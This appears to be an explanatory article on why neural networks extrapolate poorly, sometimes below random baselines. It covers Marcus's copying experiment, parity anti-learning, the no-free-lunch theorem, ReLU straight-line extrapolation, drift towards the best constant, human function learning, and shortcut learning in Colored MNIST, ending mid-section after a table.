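# Extrapolation failure in neural networks: why performance in unseen situations can fall below random action

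## What it means to do worse than random

Extrapolation failure is the tendency of a trained neural network to give poor answers for inputs unlike those in its training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training consists of feeding it examples and changing the weights a little at a time so that its outputs come closer to the right ones. A trained network often does very well on new inputs that are similar to its training examples, but it can do much worse on inputs of a different kind. In some experiments, trained networks have scored lower than a player that picks its actions at random.

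Many writers link this observation to the claim that humans cope with the unfamiliar by analogy, carrying over relations they know from familiar cases, while networks only fit the data they were trained on. The claim is older than modern deep learning. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave an early scholarly version of it, directed at psychologists who hoped to explain the mind with networks alone, without rules that operate on variables. He trained a small network to copy strings of ten binary digits from input to output. With all 1,024 possible strings in the training set, the network mastered the task. He then trained it only on even numbers, the strings that end in 0. Given a string of 1s, this network copied every digit except the last, which it output as 0. Changing the learning rate or the number of hidden units and layers did not help. In what Marcus describes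 as informal testing, adults who tried a shorter version of the puzzle consistently answered 1.

The cause is the training rule. Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes each weight by an amount proportional to the activity of the unit it leads from. The weights from an input unit that is always at 0 during training therefore never change. The output units also learn separately, so what nine units learn about copying does not transfer to a tenth whose target has always been 0. More examples of the same sort would not change this. Marcus expected that a network trained on "an X is an X" for 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth.

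He argued that people guess differently from the network, but he did not call its answer wrong in any absolute sense, since 0 is consistent with every training example. If copying is the right rule, though, an output of 0 gets the last digit of every odd number wrong, while a coin toss would get it right half the time.

Marcus's argument covered the network designs common in his day, and he allowed that it might not apply to others. People online have since argued more bluntly that today's networks cannot extrapolate at all, and that extra data only widens the region where they do not have to. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a milder belief, that deep learning works well inside its training data and poorly outside it, as a prevailing folk theory. A common reply is that neural networks are universal function approximators, so some network must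 compute the right continuation. This reply is weak because, as Marcus had already pointed out, such proofs show that suitable weights exist but not whether training will find them.

### Inside and outside the data

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a video game by reading the screen and pressing buttons. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action for the same observation. The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from and how often each occurs. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution. For example, photographs taken at night are out-of-distribution for an animal classifier trained almost entirely on daylight photographs.

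Extrapolation means giving answers for inputs outside the region that the training data cover, and interpolation means giving them for inputs inside it. "Cover" has no single definition. For Marcus, an input lay inside the "training space" if each of its feature values had appeared in training, even if the combination was new. A more common definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. For a single variable, it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest.

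Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by the hull definition nearly everything modern networks do is extrapolation. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly through a ball of *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely lands inside the hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost surely outside if *N* is below it. At 100 dimensions that threshold is already about eleven trillion points. CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs for testing image classifiers, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometrical reason, which is that in high dimensions most of a shape's volume lies close to its boundary, so new points tend to fall just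 beyond the old ones, even when both come from the same distribution.

The number of points needed can remain large even when the data fill only a thin part of their space, as photographs might. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a bent curve, where a single number fixes each point's position. The number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Replacing pixels with the internal features of a trained network helped little. With ten features picked at random from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 90 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With thirty features, the share dropped to 14% for handwritten digits, 0% for CIFAR and 1% for ImageNet.

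Networks still classify such images well, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes an input hard. Balestriero and colleagues seem to conclude only what follows from their figures. Their result does not contradict Marcus's experiment, because he used a different definition of extrapolation and reported an actual failure. It also does not settle whether distance from the hull matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise places all test samples in image classification outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

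François Chollet, who researches how to measure machine intelligence, has proposed a different criterion, which Freeborn contrasts with the hull argument. On this view, natural data lie near a low-dimensional curved surface within the larger space, called the latent manifold, and a network that has learned to flatten this surface can interpolate along it. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right: most predictions fall outside the hull but close to the manifold, and networks do badly once an input leaves the manifold. This is plausible but hard to use, because nobody can inspect the manifold of photographs directly. If we infer that an input lay off the manifold because the network failed, the explanation is circular.

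For a curve with one input variable, the convex hull of the training data is an interval, and extrapolation means predicting outside it. With photographs and games, it is safer to ask whether the test situations arose in the same way as the training situations. If they didn't, they are called out-of-distribution, regardless of where they lie relative to the hull.

### Baselines, and scores below them

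The random baseline is the score of a player that picks uniformly among the allowed actions. For questions with a fixed set of answers the corresponding figure is the chance level, the accuracy to expect from guessing: 50% with two equally likely answers, 25% with four. Raw game scores do not compare well from one game to another, so researchers often rescale them:

normalised score = (score − random baseline) / (reference score − random baseline)

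The reference is usually a skilled human or another strong player. Suppose random play in some game earns 200 points and the reference player earns 1,200. An agent with 700 points has a normalised score of 500/1,000, or 0.5. An agent with 100 points has a score of −100/1,000, or −0.1, which is negative because it did worse than random. The size of a negative score also depends on the gap between random play and the reference player. If random play in a second game also earns 200 points but the reference player earns only 250, the same shortfall of 100 points gives −100/50, or −2. That is twenty times as large as −0.1, even though the agent did not play twenty times as badly. If random play already earns the lowest possible score, no agent can do worse than random, however poor its policy.

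Chance accuracy is no evidence that a classifier has useful information about the answers, although it may have some. A classifier that is right on one half of the cases and reversed on the other half would also score at chance. Accuracy reliably below chance does indicate information, because a system without any could not miss the answers so consistently. Flach (2007) notes in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis* that, with two possible answers, inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random. A classifier that is right 30% of the time becomes one that is right 70% of the time. With ten answers, inversion gains much less. If the classifier's choice is always wrong, ruling it out and guessing among the other nine gives 11% accuracy, compared with 10% from guessing among all ten.

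Below-random scores are usually interpreted differently for agents. An agent that scores below random play may only be repeating an unhelpful action, without having any reversed knowledge of the game. For example, if a deterministic policy responds to a certain view of a maze by walking into the wall, it will see the same view again and walk into the wall again until time runs out. A random player in the same spot soon moves away and occasionally reaches the exit.

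Either reading assumes that the true score is below the baseline, which is hard to show with a small test. Random guessing on 100 two-way questions gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100, so a network's score of 45% on such a test is consistent with chance. On 1,000 questions, the same 45% is about three standard errors below chance and needs an explanation. To support a claim of worse-than-random performance, the confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the observed result reasonably well) must lie below the baseline.

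In games, the random baseline is often estimated from a limited number of rounds, so it has some error too. Selecting which results to discuss can also mislead. If a system guesses on forty tests, on average one score will fall below the 95% range by luck, and people will talk about that one. Repeated training also matters, because a thousand answers from one network are weak evidence of how another network trained by the same method would perform.

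### Learning the wrong lesson from correct examples

Learning from correct examples can make predictions worse than random guesses, as a puzzle with only eight possible inputs shows. The parity of a string of binary digits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If one of the eight three-digit strings is hidden, its parity can be predicted by copying that of its nearest neighbours, the three strings that differ from it in a single digit. This prediction is always wrong, because changing one digit changes the parity, whereas a random guess would be right half the time.

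| Hidden string | Its parity | Strings one digit away | Their parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 001, 010, 111 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 000, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |

Changing one digit always changes the parity, so all three neighbours have the opposite label. The prediction is therefore wrong in all eight cases, an accuracy of 0% against a chance level of 50%. Every training example was correct, but the method assumed that similar inputs have similar answers. That assumption works well for most problems, but in this one the most similar inputs always have opposite answers. Predicting the hidden string is extrapolation under the convex hull definition but not under Marcus's. Each hidden string is a corner of a cube,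 so it lies outside the convex hull of the other corners, but it lies inside Marcus's training space because both digits have appeared in every position.

Hiding a string whose parity is 1 leaves three 1s and four 0s among the training labels, so a learner that ignored the strings and always gave the more common label would also score 0%. A reader's comment on the blog post *Antilearning* describes this effect of the test design, in which any label over-represented in training must be under-represented in the remaining data. Longer strings with balanced labels avoid this problem. If a learner trains on a random half of the 1,024 ten-digit binary strings, with equally many labels of each kind, always giving the same label scores 50% on the hidden half. Each hidden string has ten neighbours that differ from it by one digit, and all ten are also hidden only about one time in a thousand, so nearest-neighbour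 prediction is still wrong nearly every time.

Neural networks can fail in the same way. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, trained networks on fifteen of the sixteen four-digit strings and tested them on the one left out. He varied the number of hidden units between 3 and 80 and averaged over 20 runs for each size, counting only runs in which the network had fitted its training examples almost perfectly. At every size, the error on the missing string was well above what guessing would give. C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, got the missing string wrong in all sixteen cases. Thornton gives the explanation visible in the table. Over the full set of strings, no single digit is associated with either answer, but removing one string creates a spurious association between its neighbours and the wrong answer, which the learner exploits.

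The uneven label count might also have contributed, but Thornton's comparison case suggests that it was not enough by itself. He wrote sixteen yes-or-no statements, such as "computer consumes electricity", in which every word appeared equally often with each answer. Leaving one out skews the labels just as it does with parity, yet the networks' accuracy on these statements hovered around chance. In *Parity* (1995), Thornton had also trained a decision tree on twelve of the statements, six with each answer, and found it wrong on all four that remained. Removing one of the two "no" statements about electricity, for instance, leaves two "yes" statements and one "no". When he changed the encoding to give each word its own input unit, the networks reliably got the missing statement right, but the same change did not fix the failure on four-digit parity.

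Kowalczyk's *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* reports a natural example of such data, a set of gene-activity measurements from cancer research. A range of standard methods, including neural networks, classified the training cases almost perfectly but did systematically worse than guessing on unseen cases. Kowalczyk and Chapelle, in *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, call this anti-learning and distinguish it from overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of the training sample. Overfitting should only lower accuracy towards chance, because those accidents are absent from the new cases. They observed anti-learning with small samples in many dimensions, which is also where the skewed-label problem is worst, so one natural data set is modest evidence that the effect matters in practice.

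*Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998) raises a deeper objection to the parity experiments. It argues that failures on missing parity cases permit no conclusion about backpropagation or about learning in general, because different algorithms fail in different patterns and one of them may happen to produce the intended answer. The objection has some merit, since seven strings with their labels do not determine the eighth, and parity is the rule the experimenter had in mind. The experiments do show that a learner's assumptions can be the opposite of what a given rule requires, but whether those assumptions are good in general depends on all the rules the learner might face.

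### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has the labels of four of the eight three-digit binary strings and must predict the other four. There are sixteen ways to label the remaining strings, and all sixteen agree with the training data. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the sixteen makes it right on all four strings, four make it right on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. Averaged over the sixteen labelings, the learner gets two out of four right, which is chance, regardless of how it arrived at its predictions.

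Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that every learning algorithm performs at chance on inputs outside the training set, if answers are scored only as right or wrong and accuracy is averaged uniformly over all target functions. This result is now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. An algorithm that beats chance on some functions must therefore fall below chance on others. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) had already argued that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert also showed that cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among learning methods by testing each on examples set aside from the training data, does no better when averaged over all functions than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the worst test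 result. For other ways of scoring errors, such as the squared distance from the right value, Wolpert found that some algorithms do have an advantage from the start.

The theorem shows that any learner that is ever better than chance can also be worse than chance. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it gives every function the same weight. For most of these functions, the value at one input has no connection with the value at the next. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts Schaffer's law as true but argues that it is relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". Real problems are not drawn uniformly. Photographs of cats resemble one another, for example, and a learner that assumes this will beat chance far more often than it falls below it. But the assumption has to hold in the situations the learner meets later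 as well as in training, and a uniform average over functions can't be used to estimate how often it does.

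## A network asked to continue a curve beyond its data

Mathematicians have worked out in detail the main assumption behind one common type of network's predictions outside its training data. The assumption is easiest to see in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of choosing from a list of answers. Suppose the number follows a curve, and the training examples come from only one stretch of it.

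### Why the prediction becomes a straight line

The main results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input *x*, a network with one layer of *n* such units computes

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙx + bₙ)

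where training sets all the numbers except *x*. Each unit is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The sum can change slope only at these points, so its graph is a chain of straight segments with at most *n* bends. To the right of the last bend, no unit switches on or off any more. The slope there is the sum of a·w over the units that are on, and it stays the same however large *x* becomes.

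A network with more layers also continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. Feeding one chain of straight segments into another produces a third chain, with more bends but still a finite number. With several inputs, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each region. A ray drawn outwards from the origin crosses finitely many boundaries, and after the last one the prediction along the ray is a straight line, whose slope can differ from ray to ray.

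Training data determine where the bends go. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks that could have at most twelve bends. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. Outside the training interval there are no points to determine where a bend should go, so the last segment continues in a straight line.

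This argument shows that a ReLU network's output eventually becomes straight, but the last bend could still lie far outside the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained on squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, training is equivalent to a form of regression that can be solved exactly. A network with infinitely many units need not have a last bend, so they proved how quickly its output straightens instead. Along a fixed direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and this constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin.

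Xu and colleagues then tested how soon the predictions of ordinary networks straighten out beyond the training data. They trained networks of two or four layers on simple non-linear functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, computed predictions from the edge of the training region out to ten times its size, and fitted a straight line to them. The fit was nearly perfect (an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line) in more than 96% of the results, so most of these networks' predictions were almost straight as soon as they left the training region. The main text uses the word "always", but the 96% figure, from the appendix, is safer.

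A ReLU network can therefore continue a function correctly only if the function is nearly straight along rays from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the training inputs lay between −1 and 1 or in a smaller range, and the test inputs reached as far as 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has a corner at zero but is straight along every ray. They also did well on linear functions over a wide range of settings.

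A network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, their idealised network converges to the correct linear function everywhere if the training region extends in every direction from the origin. In principle, 2*d* examples are enough for *d* inputs if they consist of one point along each of *d* perpendicular axes and its mirror image on the other side of the origin. When they restricted some inputs in the training data to only positive or only negative values, or held one input constant, the errors outside that data became much larger.

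Suppose, for example, that the target is y = x and all the training examples have positive *x*. The single unit max(0, x) fits them all perfectly, yet outputs 0 for every negative *x*. A linear regression fitted to two positive examples would also be correct for negative *x*, because it cannot bend at zero. The ReLU network is more flexible, so it needs more evidence to determine which function it learns. Marcus's copying network, whose last input digit was always 0 in training, had the same kind of gap in its data as the networks with one input held constant.

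Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, show that networks of sigmoid or tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the data. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, which may be far from the values at the edge of the data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in training was 9.

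GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, behaves more like ReLU. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but the network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² had 34 units that rose to the right and 30 that rose to the left, so its prediction sloped on both sides. At x = 200 the prediction was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Xu and colleagues also tested units that match the target function. They found that networks of tanh units extrapolate tanh functions well if the training range is wide enough. With units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not, because each added layer raises the degree of the polynomial.

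### When the line is worse than a constant

We need a baseline to judge whether a straight continuation is a reasonable guess or a terrible one. Regression has no list of answers to pick from at random, so the closest equivalent to random guessing is the best constant, the single number that gives the lowest error on the training data when predicted for every input. For squared error, this is the mean of the training outputs.

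An idealised network that has learned x² perfectly between −3 and 3, and continues in a straight line from the edge, follows the line 6x − 9 beyond 3, because the slope of x² at 3 is 6. A real ReLU network would have a slightly smaller slope, because its last segment cuts across the curve. A second idealised network that has learned sin(x) perfectly between −π and π, and also continues in a straight line, follows π − x beyond π, because the slope of the sine there is −1.

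| | x² at x = 6 | sin(x) at x = 5π/2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 36 | 1 |
| Straight continuation | 27 | about −4.7 |
| Error of the line | 9 | about 5.7 |
| Mean of the training outputs | 3 | 0 |
| Error of the mean | 33 | 1 |

For x², the line is much better than the mean because it rises with the curve. Its error at any point x beyond 3 is (x − 3)², which grows without limit but is always smaller than the mean's error.

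With the sine, the line is closer to the truth than the constant for only about 1.9 units past the edge. From then on it is further away, because the sine turns back while the line keeps falling. This is the regression counterpart of scoring below random play, since ignoring the input altogether would have given a smaller error. Even a guess drawn at random from the training outputs would do better at 5π/2, where its expected squared error is 1.5, compared with about 33 for the line.

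Trained networks show both patterns. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on sin(x) between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They report the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so always answering 0 would score 100%. Averaged over three training runs, the network's error was 0.3% inside the training interval and 155.9% outside it. The error outside is worse than always answering 0, but better than the roughly 490% the idealised straight line would have scored, because the tanh network's prediction levels off.

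They also trained a network on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested it between 2 and 10. Its error was 85.1%, slightly better than the roughly 94% that would come from always answering the training mean of 7/3 on evenly spaced test points. Neither network had data from outside its training range, but the one trained on x² did better because x² keeps rising there, as it does between 1 and 2.

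### Why the data cannot settle the continuation

It is tempting to blame the network for missing the obvious pattern in the sine. But the examples between −π and π do not show that the curve repeats. Aguilar and colleagues compare the sine with the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

which consists of the first five terms of its Taylor series. At π the two differ by about 0.007. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

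Infinitely many functions fit the training data equally well but differ outside the training interval. If one function fits the data, so does its sum with any function that is zero throughout the interval, whatever values the added function takes elsewhere. This remains true with unlimited, noise-free data from the interval, so the continuation has to come from assumptions.

With noisy data, even functions that differ slightly inside the interval can be impossible to tell apart. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for two candidates whose root-mean-square difference in the interval is at most ε. Given *n* observations with noise of standard deviation σ, no test can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of picking the right candidate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.001, σ is 0.1 and there are 100 observations, the limit is 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin.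 It applies to cross-validation too, which uses only data from the interval. A million observations would raise the limit almost to certainty for these two candidates, but no amount of data from the interval can distinguish functions that agree exactly there. The argument needs only two smooth, plausible candidates, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible functions.

By the same reasoning, universal approximation theorems don't guarantee extrapolation. They state that for any continuous function, closed and bounded region, and tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. Rocha and colleagues point out that the restriction to bounded regions is often overlooked. No finite ReLU network can stay close to x² for all *x*, because the network's slope eventually becomes constant as *x* grows, while the slope of x² keeps increasing.

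By the theorem, there is a network that matches x² all the way from −1,000 to 1,000, a region that might cover every input that matters in practice. There is also a network that matches x² between −3 and 3 and then plunges downwards outside that range. Examples from between −3 and 3 give no reason to prefer the first network over the second.

A network can extrapolate accurately when it is given the right assumption. Aguilar and colleagues gave the same kind of tanh network two inputs, sin(x) and cos(x), instead of *x*. Its error outside the training interval fell from 155.9% to 0.3%, and its error inside did not change. Every point beyond π now produces the same inputs as a point in the training interval. This helps the network a great deal, since one of the two inputs is the function it has to learn. Measured against the polynomial, the same network had an error of 99.8%.

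A more realistic source of assumptions is earlier training on other data. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on large collections of time series. Without any hint, it continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%. When they gave it values from the polynomial instead, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data. TimesFM seems to have learned from its earlier training to continue wavy data as a repeating pattern. Most people would probably also assume that the pattern repeats, but nothing in the data supported this.

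Dakhmouche and Gorji changed the network itself by combining several sub-networks of different depths. This lowered the mean squared error outside the range of the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh curve. As an assumption about how the curve continues, the new design was an improvement only for the sine.

The right assumption also helps only if it suits the rest of the method. x² becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a linear regression on the logarithms of the noisy x² data had an error of 3.2% outside the training interval. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, about as high as without the logarithms. The new inputs still lay outside the training range after the transformation, and the network did not continue the line.

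### Drift towards the best constant

So far, the networks have had one input or a few. Work on photographs and text gives a different picture. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when inputs have many dimensions, predictions often move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer available to a network that cannot see its input:

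f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N)·[L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Here y₁ to y_N are the training answers and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For squared error, f* is the mean of the training answers, which was the baseline for the sine. For a classifier trained in the usual way to output probabilities, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, f* gives each a probability of 10%.

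Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three different losses. The training data included ordinary photographs, pictures of skin lesions, faces and product reviews. Some test inputs were noisy or blurred, some were sketches instead of photographs, and some came from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the best constant. The product reviews are weaker evidence, because the unfamiliar set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes, which could by itself bring the predictions closer to the constant.

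Kang and colleagues explain this by the signal weakening as it passes through the layers. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns in its inputs, and unfamiliar images produce those patterns less than familiar ones do. The signal from an unfamiliar image therefore shrinks at each layer, until the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. They also proved, for a simplified type of deep ReLU network, that signals outside a very narrow set of patterns must fade. They assumed that unfamiliar inputs fall outside this set, though their measurements on three image datasets agree with the assumption.

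One exception came from a test in which images of handwritten digits were altered to mislead the network, a technique known as an adversarial attack. The altered images produced stronger signals than normal ones, and predictions further from the constant. The attack probably works by pushing the image towards patterns that the weights respond to.

The other exception occurred without an attacker, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained random bright and dark specks. The network predicted older ages for the speckled faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, but they did not test this. If they are right, an unfamiliar input can activate a feature the network learned in training and cause an error in a particular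 direction.

### How both findings can hold

A prediction that keeps climbing and one that settles at the mean are compatible results, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero. Part of the difference comes from the test inputs. The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns inputs that move further and further from the origin, while the theory of Kang and colleagues explicitly assumes that all inputs stay within a fixed distance of it. A photograph with noise or in an unusual style is a different kind of picture, but its pixel values are still in the normal range.

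Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the network. They limit their claim about diverging predictions to regression networks with unbounded outputs and without normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a standard size. They note that probabilities are bounded and so cannot diverge, but this doesn't explain the drift towards class frequencies. A classifier computes its probabilities from scores, and if those scores grow linearly, the probability of one class approaches 100%. Rocha and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. The fading signal is therefore an essential part of the explanation.

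A formula that Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend to modern training methods helps to connect the two cases. In its original form, due to Pedro Domingos, the prediction for an input *x* after training is

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N)·Σₙ ∫ K(x, xₙ)·(∂L/∂f at xₙ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network and the integral runs over the course of training. Each training example xₙ contributes a correction that depends on its own error at the time and on K, its similarity to *x*. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the weights would affect the outputs for both in the same way, even if the inputs themselves look nothing alike.

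If the signal from *x* vanishes before the last layer, only the last bias can still change the output. This bias affects every input equally, so all training examples are weighted equally. A single constant would be trained in the same way, so the output tends to lie near the best constant, though it may not match it exactly because the other weights are changing at the same time. If instead *x* moves away from the origin in a ReLU network, its similarity to the training examples grows in proportion to the distance, and so does the sum of the corrections. The version that Guo and colleagues prove assumes smooth units, so it does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, but it makes the two outcomes easier to compare.

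Whether a network does worse than chance depends partly on how it extrapolates. A classifier whose output no longer depends on the input gives the same answer every time, so on a test with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time, which is chance. To fall reliably below chance on such a test, a network must still respond to its inputs, but in the wrong way. In regression, a network that has reached the best constant does as well as the baseline, while one that follows a straight line can do far worse.

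Networks could still score below chance on photographs and text. Kang and colleagues measured how close predictions were to the constant, but a classifier whose predictions are close to it can still slightly favour one class for each picture. Its answer is the class it favours, and these answers could be mostly right or mostly wrong. As with the parity strings, a classifier that always gives the same answer can also score below chance if that class is rarer in the test than in training.

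The loss determines whether the constant is a good fallback. Kang and colleagues gave a network a reward of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming the same class for every picture gives an average reward of −3.5. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifted towards abstaining as the pictures became noisier. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, drifted towards the class frequencies and never abstained, so it kept losing points.

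### How people continue a curve

If people had a general way of seeing where a curve is going, they should do much better than networks on this kind of task. Psychologists have studied such tasks for decades as function learning. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Extrapolation* (DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel, 1997), 108 students had to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects a person's arousal. A bar on a screen showed the amount, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the student adjusted a second bar to predict the arousal. A third bar then showed the right answer. All 200 training amounts lay between 30 and 70. Afterwards the students made 45 predictions without feedback, 30 of them for amounts outside that range.

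Each student learned a linear, an exponential or a quadratic relation. Their predictions for values well beyond those they had seen followed the general shape of the function, with some systematic errors. Spreading the 200 trials over 20 or 50 different amounts in the same range, instead of 8, made no difference to how well they extrapolated. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of learning. The one that best matched the students' extrapolations stores the training examples and extends them in straight lines. The researchers built it that way because Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) had found that people continued even exponential growth in pollution roughly linearly.

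The possible answers differ widely for the quadratic relation, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, an arch that peaks in the middle of the training range. At x = 70, the edge of that range, y is about 177. At x = 100 the true value is about 2, while a straight line from the edge would give 77 and repeating the nearest training answer would give 177. According to *Function estimation*, some of the students followed the arch downwards and others stayed close to the values they had been trained on. The average of both groups would fall near the straight line even if no student had extrapolated that way. That a straight-line model fits the overall pattern is therefore weaker evidence about individuals than it first appears.

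Later work mostly supports a preference for straight lines, though not a universal one. *Function Learning with an Ensemble of Linear Experts and Off-The-Shelf Category-Learning Models* (Harris and Minda, 2005) summarises earlier findings that people learn linear functions more easily than curved ones and extrapolate less accurately than they interpolate. The paper also discusses a successor to the model of DeLosh and colleagues. This successor contains many straight lines and learns which one to use for which inputs. Its output is a chain of straight pieces, much like that of a ReLU network, though it arrives at them in a different way.

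*Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* reports that polynomials of the correct degree or higher best explained people's answers in the test regions, which suggests they had learned the curve. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* calls the human bias towards linear relations well known, but reports that a non-linear model fitted people's judgements better in its own task. In that model, one quantity pulls another towards a target value, a pattern people may have recognised from everyday life.

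People also disagree about how to continue a curve when the data allow more than one continuation. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment in which the training examples formed a V between 80 and 120. Outside that range, some people extended the two arms of the V, and others continued with a zigzag of further Vs. Both groups had learned the examples, and both continuations fit them. Prior knowledge seems to influence such choices. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a Purdue University dissertation, found that people tended to fall back on what they already believed when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. TimesFM did something similar when it continued the polynomial as a sine wave.

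## Classifiers that fall below chance when a familiar cue reverses

A classifier that reliably scores below chance must be responding to its input in the wrong way. The cause is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can tell the animals apart by the colour of the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

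*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), following earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, describes shortcut learning as a general failure of training methods that only minimise the error on the training examples. Such methods produce the easiest rule that predicts the answers, whether or not it holds elsewhere. The usual check, testing on a random portion of the data held out from training, does not reveal the problem because the shortcut works just as well on that portion as on the rest.

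### Digits in misleading colours

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST, in which they controlled exactly how well the shortcut, colour, predicted the label. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a digit's shape predicts its final label 75% of the time. They coloured images red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour of 20% of the images in one half of the training data, 10% in the other half, and 90% in the test data.

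The design determines what simple rules would score. For comparison, the table also includes a test with random colours, which Arjovsky and colleagues did not run.

| Rule | Training | Test with random colours | Test with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 50% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

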